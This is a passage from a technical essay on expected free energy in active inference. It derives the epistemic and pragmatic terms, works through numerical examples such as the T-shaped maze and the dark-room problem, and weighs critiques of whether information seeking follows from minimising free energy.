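The mutual information is the epistemic value. The pragmatic value is Σ q(o | π) log₂ p̃(o), the average log probability of the observations under the agent's preferences. It is never above zero, and it is lowest when the agent expects observations that have very low probability under those preferences.

The second form starts from the same bracket and uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the posterior as q(s | o, π) = p(o | s) q(s | π) / q(o | π). The two copies of log₂ q(s | π) cancel, which leaves

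log₂ q(o | π) − log₂ p̃(o) − log₂ p(o | s)

Averaging this gives

G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o) ) + Σ q(s | π) H(o | s)

The divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The last term, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observation when the state is known. In an example from *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), observations are pure noise everywhere except near food, so ambiguity is lowest at the food. Minimizing ambiguity therefore leads the agent to places where it can find out what state the environment is in.

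The 80% test of a yes-or-no question with even odds can serve as a check if we give the agent made-up preferences of 0.75 for a "yes" reading and 0.25 for a "no". The agent expects each reading half the time, so the average surprisal under its preferences is 0.5 × 0.415 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.21 bits. The test's expected information gain is 0.28 bits, so the first form of expected free energy gives 1.21 − 0.28 = 0.93 bits.

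In the second form, the risk is the divergence between an even split and preferences of 0.75 and 0.25, which is 0.21 bits. The ambiguity is the entropy of the reading given the state, which is 0.72 bits for an 80–20 split. They add up to 0.93 bits, the same total as in the first form. The two forms differ only in where they put the entropy of the reading, which is 1 bit here. Adding it to the risk gives the first form's 1.21 bits, and subtracting the ambiguity from it gives the first form's 0.28 bits.

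These numbers also show how much probability of the preferred outcome the agent will give up for information. Suppose it could instead use a device that gives random readings with known odds. The agent would learn nothing from the device, but might see "yes" more often than with the test. It chooses the test unless the device shows "yes" more than about 67% of the time, so it will give up roughly 17 percentage points in the probability of "yes" for the information. With stronger preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, the agent is less curious and switches to the device at 54%.

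### When the two forms agree

The two forms are equal if the agent's preferences are about observations and it computes its predicted posterior by applying Bayes' rule exactly to its own forecast. They may differ if an implementation approximates the posterior.

The two forms can also differ when the preferences are about hidden states. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, define risk as the divergence of predicted states from preferred states. The sum of risk and ambiguity is then an upper bound on the form with information and preferred observations. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) also define preferences over states.

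The gap can be large. If the agent in the example prefers the two states with probabilities 0.917 and 0.083, the 80% test turns these into preferred probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the readings. Risk is then 0.86 bits over states and 0.21 bits over readings, which gives totals of 1.58 and 0.93 bits. The difference of 0.65 bits is the average divergence between what the agent would believe after a reading and what it would believe if its preferred distribution over states were true. Two papers can therefore report different values of "expected free energy" for the same policy.

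### Flat preferences and expected utility

If the agent has no preference between observations, p̃(o) is the same for all of them, so the pragmatic value is the same for every policy. Only the mutual information then differs between policies. The agent chooses between them by Lindley's expected information gain, as a Bayesian experimenter would.

The risk and ambiguity form gives the same ranking, though less obviously. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016) explain in *Active inference and learning* that an agent without preferences avoids closing its eyes, because its observations would then hardly vary, and avoids noisy restaurants, because what it hears there depends too little on what people are saying. The table gives values in bits for similar cases, where an agent has flat preferences over two possible readings.

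| Source of the reading | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same reading | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% test | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Test that is always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The source that always gives the same reading has no ambiguity, like a room that is always dark. An agent that minimised ambiguity alone would rate it as highly as a perfect test. An agent that minimises expected free energy avoids the constant source if its preferences over observations are flat, because the risk term then penalises predictable readings. If its preferences over states are flat instead, the risk term rewards policies whose resulting state is hard to predict, whether or not the agent will learn which state it is in.

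Removing the epistemic term instead leaves −Σ q(o | π) log₂ p̃(o), and minimising this is the same as maximising expected utility, with the log preference as the utility. Sajid and colleagues describe active inference as the sum of Bayesian decision theory and optimal Bayesian design. But any sum of two scores reduces to one of them when the other is removed, so these special cases do not show that one bit of information should count as much as one bit of preference.

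Removing only the ambiguity term instead produces an agent that tries to match its preferred distribution, which engineers call KL control. With preferences of 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", this agent prefers a random device that shows "yes" 75% of the time, which has zero risk, to one that always shows "yes", which has a risk of 0.42 bits. Under the full score, the random device also has an ambiguity of 0.81 bits, so the agent prefers the reliable one.

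### States and parameters

So far the unknown has been a hidden state, such as whether a room is lit, which can change from one moment to the next. An agent may also be unsure about the fixed parameters of its model, such as how reliable its light sensor is. Writers on active inference often call information about states salience and information about parameters novelty.

With θ for the parameters, the total information from an observation splits into

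I(o; s, θ | π) = I(o; s | π) + I(o; θ | s, π)

The first term on the right is salience and the second is novelty. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) treats them as a single information gain in a model whose unknowns include both the state and the parameters. The *Variational Inference* paper gives the parameters a prior that does not depend on the policy. An agent's actions can therefore change the state but not the parameters, though they can affect what the agent learns about the parameters.

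Novelty gives the agent a reason to enter the third room. In the lit room, it already knows that faces and objects are equally frequent. Suppose the third room contains either only faces or only objects, and the agent thinks both equally likely. It expects the same observations in both rooms, with an average surprisal of 1.03 bits under its preference for light. But one look into the third room would give it one bit of information about what the room contains, so the room's expected free energy is only 0.03 bits. After this look, the expected free energy goes back up to 1.03 bits, and the agent has no further reason to prefer the room.

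The two kinds of information are not always this easy to separate. For example, suppose a light sensor is equally likely to be perfect or completely random, and the room is equally likely to be lit or dark. One reading gives 0.19 bits of salience and 0.31 bits of novelty, half a bit in total. Yet the agent still thinks the sensor equally likely to be perfect or random, because both kinds of sensor show "bright" half the time. The reading has instead made its beliefs about the sensor and the room depend on each other. The novelty is of no use to the agent until it learns the state. If it saw "bright" and later finds out that the room was lit, the probability that the sensor is perfect rises to two thirds.

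The split also depends on whether the formula takes the states or the parameters first. If the parameters come first, their term is zero and the state term is the full half bit. A designer who wants a selector to learn about parameters should therefore score I(o; θ | π) directly, unless something else will reveal the states.

### A mouse in a T-shaped maze

The standard demonstration of epistemic value is a simulated T-shaped maze that Friston and others introduced in 2015. Friston and colleagues reused it in 2016, and Sajid and colleagues adapted it to compare three ways of choosing actions. An animal starts at the centre of the maze. One of the two upper arms contains food, and the lower arm contains a cue that shows where the food is. The animal has two moves and cannot leave an upper arm after entering it.

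In both papers the generative model has eight hidden states, one for each combination of four locations and two possible places for the food. The model encodes how the maze works, including a 98% chance of a reward in the correct arm, but the animal doesn't know at the start which arm that is. Friston and colleagues set the preferences at +3 for a reward, −3 for no reward and 0 for everything else. These are natural logarithms, so the animal expects a reward about 20 times as strongly as a neutral observation. Sajid and colleagues used +6 and −6, which raises the ratio to about 400.

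Under these preferences, choosing an upper arm blindly has an average utility of zero, the same as staying at the centre. Visiting the cue also has a utility of zero, but it gives one bit of information about where the food is. Entering an upper arm would give 0.86 bits, but the animal would then be stuck there. Once the cue has shown the correct arm, going there has an average utility of 5.76 nats (8.3 bits) with Sajid and colleagues' preferences.

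Sajid and colleagues ran each of their three agents for 50 trials.

| What the agent optimised | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Stayed at the centre or went to the cue, with equal probability | After the cue, the left arm; otherwise any of the three arms |
| Expected information gain | Went to the cue | Stayed there or returned to the centre |
| Expected free energy | Went to the cue | Entered the arm with the food |

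The agent that maximised information ignored the food, because it had nothing left to learn after the cue. The expected-utility agent had no reason to seek the cue, although it would have had one if it had planned to choose its second move based on the cue. On the first trial, this agent waited at the centre and then entered the wrong arm.

Other descriptions of the maze predict different behavior from an agent without epistemic value. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* predicts that it will go directly to one of the upper arms and miss the reward half the time, at least until it learns from trial and error. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* also predicts that a purely goal-directed agent will skip the cue. In Sajid and colleagues' simulation, however, no agent went directly to an upper arm. All the first moves have the same average utility, so which one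 the agent makes may depend on details of the implementation. Regardless of these details, such an agent is predicted not to value the cue for its information.

Sajid and colleagues also kept a score, which the agents did not use. Finding the food by way of the cue earned 5 points, going directly to it earned 10, and failing to find it lost 10. The agent that minimised expected free energy went to the cue and then to the food in all 50 trials, scoring about 250 points. But the food was in the same arm in 46 of the trials, so an agent that always went directly to that arm would have scored about 420, ignoring the 2% of cases in which the correct arm gives no reward. Sajid and colleagues had removed their agents' ability to learn from earlier trials, so the active inference agent began every trial with the same uncertainty about where the food was and went to the cue to resolve it.

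Friston and colleagues let their agent learn how often the food was on each side. They ran 32 trials, moving the food in the first few and then leaving it in the same place. The agent visited the cue first for about 20 trials, then began going directly to the food. The cue provides less information as the agent becomes more certain, falling from 1 bit at even odds to 0.29 bits when the agent is 95% sure where the food is. Going directly also lets the agent receive the reward for two time steps instead of one.

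These simulations confirm that the formula behaves as intended when the agent is given a correct model of the maze. They do not test whether animals explore for this reason, or whether the term still works when the agent must learn how the maze works.

### Models in which every action is equally informative

The epistemic term can influence a choice only if some actions are more informative than others. In linear-Gaussian models, a widely used class, all actions are equally informative. These models assume that the state changes linearly, that each observation is a linear function of the state plus noise, and that all uncertainty follows bell curves. Engineers use them to track moving objects, with a method called the Kalman filter.

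Let the agent's predicted state have variance Σ, and let its observation equal the state plus noise with variance R. The information gain is then

I(s; o | π) = ½ log₂( 1 + Σ/R )

The predicted position of the state does not appear in this formula. An action that only shifts the state moves the centre of the bell curve and leaves Σ unchanged. If R is also constant, every such action brings the same information. The term then has no effect on which of these actions the agent chooses, so its choice depends only on its preferences.

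Corva credits the general proof to Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, who showed that this happens for every policy and any number of future steps. They also found that an agent scored on information alone can have a reason to explore only if its actions change the dynamics themselves, because actions that only add a push do not affect the variance.

Corva's contribution is to let the noise depend on the state, as when a camera works badly in the dark. In his example, the agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and its predicted variance is 2 either way. With a constant noise variance of 1, both actions bring 0.79 bits of information. He then sets the noise variance to 1 + x², where *x* is the position, which is 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2. Staying still brings 0.79 bits, but moving now brings only 0.24. After the observation, the variance of the agent's belief would be 0.67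 if it stayed and 1.43 if it moved.

Corva proves that for a single sensor reading, information gain will differ between policies whenever the agent's actions can move its predicted state to places with different noise. This can fail with several readings. He constructs a case with two readings in which one gets noisier as the other gets clearer, so the agent learns different things from each action but always gains 0.79 bits in total.

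Control engineers have studied the same boundary since the 1970s under the name "dual effect", which means that an action affects both the state and how well the controller will know it. Corva's result therefore connects the two fields. He acknowledges that his theorem is about an agent that approximates the posterior with a bell curve and evaluates the noise at a single predicted position. When noise depends on the state, the exact posterior is no longer a bell curve, and he leaves open whether it would show the same effect. The paper also does not show that such an agent explores well. The agent in his example would always be drawn to position 0 for information, because the sensor works best there.

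With constant noise, the ambiguity term is the same for every policy, but the information gain can still vary because some policies lead to a wider range of possible states than others. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) states that no current world model based on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) calculates this gain. JEPAs are neural networks that predict a learned summary of their input instead of the raw pixels.

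### Wrong signs and substitutes

Programmers can rarely calculate the epistemic term exactly in large neural networks, so they approximate it, and some approximations have rewarded the opposite of exploration. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier systems and built their own. They tested it with five definitions of expected free energy on a task in which the agent moves simple shapes in an image. Only the agents that maximised reward solved the task, while a version that minimised expected free energy kept choosing the action "down".

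Their explanation is that this version's epistemic term compared two beliefs about the next state, the agent's prediction before seeing the next image and its inference afterwards. The agent tried to make the two as similar as possible, but a large difference means that it has learned something, so it was in effect avoiding information. By always choosing "down", it became very good at predicting what "down" does. Its average reward for this was zero, whereas its other actions had a negative expected reward, so it had no reason to change, much like an agent that stays in a dark room.

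If the agent adds the information gain instead of subtracting it, the 80% test scores 1.21 + 0.28 = 1.49 bits instead of 0.93. A coin toss gives no information, so it scores 1.21 either way. The agent prefers the lower score, so it should choose the test, but with the wrong sign it chooses the coin toss.

The formula in Millidge's 2020 system, as Champion and colleagues reproduce it, has the same sign, so the change in belief is added to the quantity that the agent minimises. Their own criticism is that the formula refers to hidden states, while the code has none and appears to use the agent's squared prediction error instead. The agent still learned to balance a pole on a cart, but reward alone can be enough for this common test, so success on such a task does not show that the epistemic term works.

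Champion and colleagues also examined a system by Fountas and others, which did solve the task with the shapes. Fountas and others separate what the agent learns about states from what it learns about parameters, but they assume without proof that the two are independent. They also treat the parameters as unknown quantities in expected free energy but as ordinary network weights in variational free energy. Champion and colleagues offer a derivation that avoids the independence assumption, but they conclude that the right epistemic term for deep active inference is still an open question.

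Other systems replace the information gain with a quantity that is easier to calculate. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five separate parts, each of which predicts the next state in a driving simulator. The planner uses the disagreement between these predictions as epistemic value. The predictions should agree where the training data are sufficient and disagree where more data would help. This disagreement is closer to novelty than to salience, because it reflects uncertainty about how the world works rather than about the present situation. Kwon and colleagues also gave it a weight of only 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the agent's preferences, so the two no longer count equally in the score.

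They then tested whether the planner could detect when it had lost track of an obstacle. After the network had seen the actual images, a separate detector distinguished sequences with obstacles from clear ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The obstacles faded as the network predicted further ahead, and after 15 steps the score had fallen to 0.71. The disagreement between the five parts scored only 0.52, because all five lost the obstacles in the same way. Without access to the obstacles' true coordinates, the car avoided none of them.

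The experiment used one trained network on a few fixed routes, and the detector had been trained on states based on real images, which may explain some of its decline on imagined ones. The experiment also tested the disagreement score only as a warning signal, not as a guide to exploration. Even so, it shows a weakness that the score shares with the exact formula it replaces, because both measure uncertainty only within the agent's own model. If all five predictions make the same mistake, the disagreement score is low and gives the planner no reason to investigate.

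## Whether information seeking follows from minimising free energy

Many learning algorithms explore because a programmer has added a bonus for novelty or information to a formula that otherwise rewards only success. Defenders of active inference claim that their agents are curious without such a bonus, because curiosity follows from minimising free energy. If they are right, the free energy principle explains why agents seek information. Otherwise, epistemic value is just another added bonus, though it may still be useful.

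### The argument from self-consistency

The usual derivation comes from a 2015 paper by Friston and others. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, restate it as a reductio ad absurdum, which tries to show that the alternative contradicts itself. Its steps are:

1. Everything inside an agent changes so as to minimise free energy, including whatever determines its choice of policy.
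2. That choice depends on the agent's prior beliefs about which policy it will follow.
3. If the agent expected to follow policies that lead to high free energy, it would tend to follow them, and so would not be an agent that minimises free energy.
4. Its only consistent belief is that it will follow policies that minimise free energy in the future.
5. The free energy of a future under a given policy is the expected free energy of that policy.

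The agent must therefore minimise expected free energy, and because this score includes information gain, it will seek information.

The argument covers only agents that have beliefs about their own future actions, so it doesn't apply to rocks. Step 4 gives these agents a reason to minimise some measure of future free energy, but doesn't determine which one. Variational free energy is calculated from an actual observation, so applying it to future observations requires choosing how to extend the formula. Epistemic value enters the argument only at step 5, where expected free energy is assumed to be the right extension.

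### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues argue that a proper extension should keep two properties of variational free energy. It should measure the divergence between the agent's posterior belief and its generative model, and it should never be smaller than the surprisal it stands in for. They propose the Free Energy of the Future:

FEF(π) = Σ q(o, s | π) [ log₂ q(s | o, π) − log₂ p̃(o, s) ]

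The only difference from expected free energy is in the first logarithm. Expected free energy has q(s | π) there, the agent's belief before the observation, whereas this formula has q(s | o, π), its belief afterwards. Variational free energy also uses the belief that the agent holds once it has the observation. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves

FEF(π) − G(π) = Σ q(o, s | π) log₂( q(s | o, π) / q(s | π) ) = I(s; o | π)

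Expected free energy is therefore the Free Energy of the Future minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is there "by construction" and doesn't come from variational inference.

They also split the new quantity into complexity and accuracy, as one can with variational free energy:

FEF(π) = I(s; o | π) − Σ q(o, s | π) log₂ p̃(o | s)

Information gain now has a plus sign. It is the complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs are expected to move, so an agent that minimises the total tries to keep this movement small. Millidge and colleagues say that such an agent pursues its goals while exploring as little as possible.

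That description is too strong if the agent's inference is exact. In the 80% test, with preferences of 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", complexity is 0.28 bits and the accuracy term is 0.93 bits, for a total of 1.21. For a coin toss, complexity is zero and the accuracy term is 1.21 bits. The test moves the agent's beliefs by 0.28 bits, but the new beliefs account for the reading better by the same amount, so the agent is indifferent between the test and the coin toss.

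An agent that minimises the Free Energy of the Future avoids some observations if its preferences are about hidden states. The quantity then equals the divergence of predicted from preferred states plus the entropy of the observations. If there are two equally likely states and the agent has no preference between them, a source that always gives the same reading scores 0 bits, while a coin toss and a perfect test both score 1. The agent minimises this score, so it chooses the constant source, much as the critics' agent chooses the dark room. In neither version does the agent have a reason to look for information.

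In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, Ortega and Braun (2015) accept that such terms can be read as exploration bonuses under certain conditions, but suggest a complementary reading from the study of bounded rationality, which deals with agents with limited computing resources. On this reading, the terms represent the resources needed to process information. For example, an agent that starts out equally inclined towards two policies and ends up certain of one has processed 1 bit of information, and an agent with little capacity might do better to stay undecided. The plus sign in the Free Energy of the Future fits this reading well, since it makes the 0.28 bits a penalty for revising the agent's belief. The same number is a benefit in expected free energy, so an information term in a free-energy formula does not by itself show that the agent is curious.

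### Upper and lower bounds

Variational free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of an observation. For a future observation, the corresponding target is the expected surprisal under the agent's preferences, −Σ q(o | π) log₂ p̃(o). In terms of this target, the two candidates are

FEF(π) = expected surprisal + posterior error

G(π) = expected surprisal + posterior error − information gain

The posterior error is the average divergence of the agent's approximate posterior from the exact one. It is never negative, so the Free Energy of the Future is never below the expected surprisal. Expected free energy can be above or below it. In the example with the 80% test, exact inference gives an expected surprisal of 1.21 bits and an expected free energy of 0.93 bits, so expected free energy is a lower bound. If the agent instead keeps its even belief whatever the reading, its posterior error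 is 0.32 bits and its information gain is zero. The Free Energy of the Future and expected free energy are then both 1.53 bits, and both are upper bounds. Millidge and colleagues expect this second case to be rare, because inference reduces the error while the agent looks for policies with a large information gain.

Lowering a lower bound on a quantity does not necessarily lower the quantity itself. The agent prefers the 80% test to a random device that shows "yes" 60% of the time, even though the device has a lower expected surprisal (1.05 bits, compared with 1.21 for the test). This preference may well be sensible, but the agent is not minimising expected surprisal at that step.

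A defender can answer that the conflict is temporary. Once the agent has learned what it can, the information gain falls to zero and expected free energy equals expected surprisal. What the agent has learned may then help it get better observations. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument. They point out that people justify ad hoc exploration bonuses in the same way, by saying that exploration is a disadvantage at first but helps later. They also limit their result to objectives that score each future time step separately, and suspect that deriving optimal exploration would require linking the steps and including learning.

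### The Free Energy of the Expected Future

Millidge and colleagues wanted to keep the curiosity and give it a better foundation. They start from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts resemble what it wants. This requires an accurate model, which the agent learns from experience and uses for inference, and a biased model, a temporary copy that favours the agent's goals. The Free Energy of the Expected Future is the divergence between them:

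FEEF(π) = KL( q(o, s | π) ‖ p̃(o, s) )

The two models separate forecasts from goals, as the preference version of active inference does. Unlike expected free energy, the formula also becomes variational free energy when the observation is known, so the agent can use one objective for perception and planning.

Millidge and colleagues then rewrite the formula as

FEEF(π) = Σ q(s | π) KL( q(o | s) ‖ p̃(o) ) − I(s; o | π)

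Information gain again has a minus sign, and they conclude that the agent will explore exactly as one that minimises expected free energy does. But the other term also changes with the quality of the observation. The table gives the values in bits for three sources that each show "yes" half the time, assuming preferences of 0.75 and 0.25 and exact inference.

| Source of the reading | Information gain | Free Energy of the Future | Expected free energy | Free Energy of the Expected Future |
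|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 80% test | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Test that is always right | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Only expected free energy distinguishes a good test from a coin flip. The first term of the Free Energy of the Expected Future falls when observations are noisy, which exactly offsets the information gain. Millidge and colleagues notice this preference for noise but describe it as an additional exploratory drive. If the accurate and biased models agree about what each observation implies for the hidden state, as they do here, the divergence between the models reduces to the divergence between their distributions over observations. This leaves only risk, so the agent has no reason to prefer the test to the coin. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* reaches the same result by starting from expected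 free energy. Completing it to form a proper variational free energy cancels the ambiguity term and again leaves only risk.

The agent could still seek information if its biased model gave accurate readings a high probability. Suppose the model gives the states equal probability but gives readings a 99% chance of being right. The coin toss then scores 2.33 bits, the 80% test 0.62 and the perfect test 0.01, so the agent chooses the perfect test, which has the lowest score. It does so because someone built a preference for reliable readings into the model of what the agent wants.

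### Derivations from steady-state physics

Some defenders start from physics instead of from an agent's beliefs about itself. The steady-state distribution of a persistent system gives the probability of finding it in each of its characteristic states. In their mathematical introduction to the free energy principle, Friston and colleagues show that one part of such a system's motion carries it towards more probable states and another circulates it among equally probable ones. If the steady-state distribution represents the agent's preferences, moving towards probable states looks like pursuing a goal.

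According to Millidge and colleagues, this approach recasts the problem in terms of a quantity called Gibbs free energy and obtains expected free energy as a special case. They object that one then has to explain why an agent should minimise Gibbs free energy. A steady state also leaves much about behaviour open, because a system can have one whether it hardly moves or roams widely. Friston and colleagues note that the early steps of their argument apply equally to steady states with high or low entropy, and that they later narrow the account to low entropy to describe living things.

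Millidge and colleagues also examine a proof that Parr published in 2019. The proof uses the fact that a divergence is never negative to show that the Free Energy of the Future is at least as large as the entropy of the predicted observations. It then obtains expected free energy by assuming that the agent's posterior equals its prior. But an agent whose beliefs don't change after an observation has learned nothing from it, so the assumption removes the information gain that the proof was supposed to justify. Millidge and colleagues think the assumption might be defensible in continuous time, once inference has settled, but not for an agent that plans in discrete steps. They leave open whether the continuous-time theory contains a better derivation.

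### Epistemic priors

More recent work accepts that ordinary free energy lacks the term and changes the model instead. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* multiplies the generative model by a prior for the agent's goals and by three "epistemic priors", which make informative futures more probable:

- A policy gets more weight if the states it leads to are hard to predict.
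- A state gets more weight if the observations it produces are easy to predict.
- A combination of state and observation gets more weight if it would teach the agent more about the model's parameters.

The weights are exponentials of entropies and divergences. Before normalisation, for instance, a state with a perfect sensor has a weight of 1, one with an 80% accurate sensor has 0.61, and one whose sensor is no better than a coin toss has 0.5. The paper proves that the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the agent's policies plus a complexity term. Minimising free energy in this model therefore favours policies with low expected free energy.

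In the experiments, whether an agent needed epistemic priors to succeed depended on the task. In 200 runs of a version of the T-shaped maze, the agent with epistemic priors went to the cue and found the reward every time. Two agents that minimised free energy without them never went to the cue, and found the reward in 48% and 52% of runs. In a larger task, in which the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the agent with the priors succeeded in 89% of runs, but so did one of the agents without them. The key and door came into view as the agent moved around, so it didn't need a separate reason to look for them.

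The maze result supports Millidge and colleagues, because the agents that minimised free energy without the additional priors did not seek information. The paper states that these priors do not express anything an agent might intuitively believe and were constructed to yield expected free energy. An ordinary prior is what the agent believes before it makes an observation, but these priors depend on the posterior that the agent is still computing, so a program has to find a posterior and a set of priors that are consistent with each other.

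Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, explains that expected free energy is not a variational free energy for any fixed model, because it contains the agent's own conditional beliefs inside the logarithm. This weakens its connection with surprise. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal under a particular model, so if the model changes along with the belief, a lower free energy may only mean that the model has changed.

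In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) write the same objective as the free energy of the original model plus a correction. For each time step, the correction adds the uncertainty in the observation given the state and the parameters, and subtracts the uncertainty in the next state given the previous state and the action. Other corrections to the same free energy give other methods, such as ordinary planning or a search for the single most probable explanation, and a correction of zero gives standard inference. Active inference therefore belongs to the same family as these methods, but because they all share the free energy, the agent's information seeking must come from the correction.

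The main benefit of this work is that treating planning as a variational problem lets programmers break it into local calculations, so the amount of computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. However, Waldeck shows that a standard shortcut for learning parameters, which treats beliefs about them as independent of beliefs about states and observations, reduces the novelty term to zero. In the earlier example of a light sensor that is either perfect or random, the 0.31 bits of novelty would fall to zero. His solution gives each planned step its own copy of the parameter beliefs and holds these copies fixed during planning. The agent therefore doesn't account for learning less from a second look at the same thing, although replanning after each action limits the error.

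Explaining curiosity by epistemic priors makes it an assumption about a particular kind of creature that needs testing, rather than a consequence of the free energy principle, as originally claimed. This holds even if, as a defender might argue, every model needs priors and evolution could have supplied epistemic priors just as it supplied a preference for light, which may be true of animals.

### A minimum on mutual information

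*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* constrains the solution and leaves the model unchanged. It uses Bethe free energy, a version of variational free energy that adds up contributions from small parts of a model. The agent minimises this quantity subject to the constraint that the average mutual information between its future observations and the unknowns is at least as large as the entropy of its preferences. The paper argues for a constraint because information seeking is something the designer wants from the agent, and shouldn't appear in the model as if it were prior knowledge.

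A constraint of this kind produces a multiplier, which the program solves for and which acts as a weight on information gain. If the agent would gather enough information anyway, the weight is zero and the agent has no epistemic drive. Otherwise, the weight rises until the agent gathers enough. At a weight of exactly 1, the agent chooses policies with the same probabilities as one that minimises expected free energy. In 200 simulated trials of the T-shaped maze, the two sets of probabilities agreed to within rounding error.

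A weight of 1 has no special status in this scheme. Suppose an agent can choose between the 80% test and a coin toss, both of which show "yes" half the time. With preferences of 0.99 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no", the entropy of the preferences is 0.08 bits. Choosing between the sources at random already yields more than that, 0.14 bits on average, so the weight is zero and the agent is indifferent between them. With preferences of 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.81 bits, more than either source can supply, and the weight rises to whatever maximum the programmer has set. The weight is 1 only if the preference for "yes" is about 0.978. The constraint shows what demand for information would make an agent behave as expected free energy prescribes, but it doesn't explain why an agent should have that demand.

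The paper's second experiment used a grid in which the cue lay at the end of a side corridor. The constrained agent visited the cue in all 200 trials and found the reward in 84% of them. Its required minimum was higher than any policy could reach, so its weight on information was at the maximum of 1,000. The agent that minimised ordinary expected free energy never visited the cue, because it would have lost more by arriving late than it gained from the information. It found the reward in 45% of trials. When the experimenter changed this agent's preferences to make a wrong guess worse than waiting, it visited the cue every time and missed the reward only once.

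## The reply that agents leave the room to learn

Even an agent that likes the dark may have a reason to leave a dark room if it doesn't know what is outside. Seth and colleagues gave this answer to Sun and Firestone in 2020, arguing that an agent has to keep surprise low over a long period and must know enough about its surroundings to choose its actions well. Leaving the room may raise surprise for a while, but it also reduces the agent's uncertainty and so helps it avoid surprise later, which is why they say it has to be "a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present".

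In this form, the reply denies the second premise of the dark-room argument, because the room is not the least surprising place in the long run. But Seth and colleagues turn the reply into a calculation by having the agent minimise expected free energy, which subtracts the expected information gain from surprisal. Such an agent can leave the room even if the room is the least surprising place available. This version of the reply therefore denies the first premise, that agents act only to minimise surprise.

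According to the reply from expectations, an agent leaves the dark room because its preferences give darkness a low probability, and staying longer doesn't change those preferences. Seth and colleagues accept that reply, but their own reply also covers an agent that mildly prefers the dark. Such an agent leaves to learn something it doesn't know, so its reason for leaving can disappear once it has found out.

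### To look or to stay

Suppose an agent is sitting in a dark room near a beach. If it stays as it is, it observes "dark". If it looks out of the door, it sees a red or a green flag, which is a 90% reliable sign of whether the sea is rough or calm. The agent thinks rough and calm equally likely. Its preferences give darkness a probability of 0.4 and each flag 0.3, so darkness is its favourite observation. (The numbers are invented, and the scores that follow are arithmetic on them.)

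Staying scores 1.32 bits, the surprisal of darkness under these preferences. Either flag has a surprisal of 1.74 bits, but seeing one brings 0.53 bits of information about the sea. Looking therefore scores 1.21 bits, less than staying, so the agent looks. Once it has seen a red flag, it is 90% sure that the sea is rough. A second look with an independent error would bring only 0.21 bits, so it stays in.

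| Preference for darkness | What the agent has seen | Score for staying | Score for looking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Nothing yet | 1.32 | 1.21 | Looks |
| 0.4 | One flag | 1.32 | 1.53 | Stays |
| 0.5 | Nothing yet | 1.00 | 1.47 | Stays |

The agent in the last row gives each of the two flags a preferred probability of 0.25. It never looks, although it has as much to learn as the first agent.

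If the flags carried no information, the agent would look only if its preference for darkness were below one third, the same threshold as in the earlier example with faces and objects. The 90% flag raises this threshold to 0.42, and a perfectly reliable flag would raise it to 0.5. A richer view doesn't raise it further. Expected free energy also equals risk plus ambiguity, and ambiguity is never negative, so the score for looking is at least as high as its risk. If darkness has more than half of the preferred probability, everything outside shares the rest, and the risk of looking is always greater than the score for staying. An agent that scores one step at a time will then never look, however much there is to learn.

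Seth and colleagues say they are not just redefining surprise, because their formula makes specific predictions, for example about where people will move their eyes. This is a fair defence of the epistemic term, because a modeller who has fixed the generative model cannot freely choose the information gain. The modeller can still choose the preferences, though, and the agent's behaviour flips between 0.4 and 0.5. Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, cites a 1981 theorem that any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors.

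The example also casts doubt on the claim that curiosity lowers surprise enough later to make up for the surprise it causes at first. Looking adds 0.42 bits to this agent's surprisal, and knowing about the sea doesn't make darkness less surprising afterwards. Over ten steps, an agent that looks once and then stays in has a total surprisal of 13.6 bits, against 13.2 for an agent that never looks. The agent looked because the score rewards information directly, and it planned only one step ahead.

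Suppose instead that the information is useful and saves the agent an average of 0.1 bits at every later step. After five steps, the savings make up for the surprisal that looking added. But an agent with no epistemic term that only added up its surprisal over ten steps would also look, as long as it could plan to act on what it saw. Seth and colleagues describe the epistemic terms as mediating between short-term and long-term free energy, which conflates two reasons for looking. Long-range planning is enough to explain curiosity that lowers total surprisal. The epistemic term makes a difference when curiosity doesn't lower it, or when the agent can't plan far enough ahead to know that it will.

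A changing world keeps the agent curious for longer. If the sea has a 5% chance of switching between rough and calm at each step, the agent's confidence falls from 90% towards 50%. After five steps it is only 74% sure, and looking again is worthwhile.

### A simulated rat with and without curiosity

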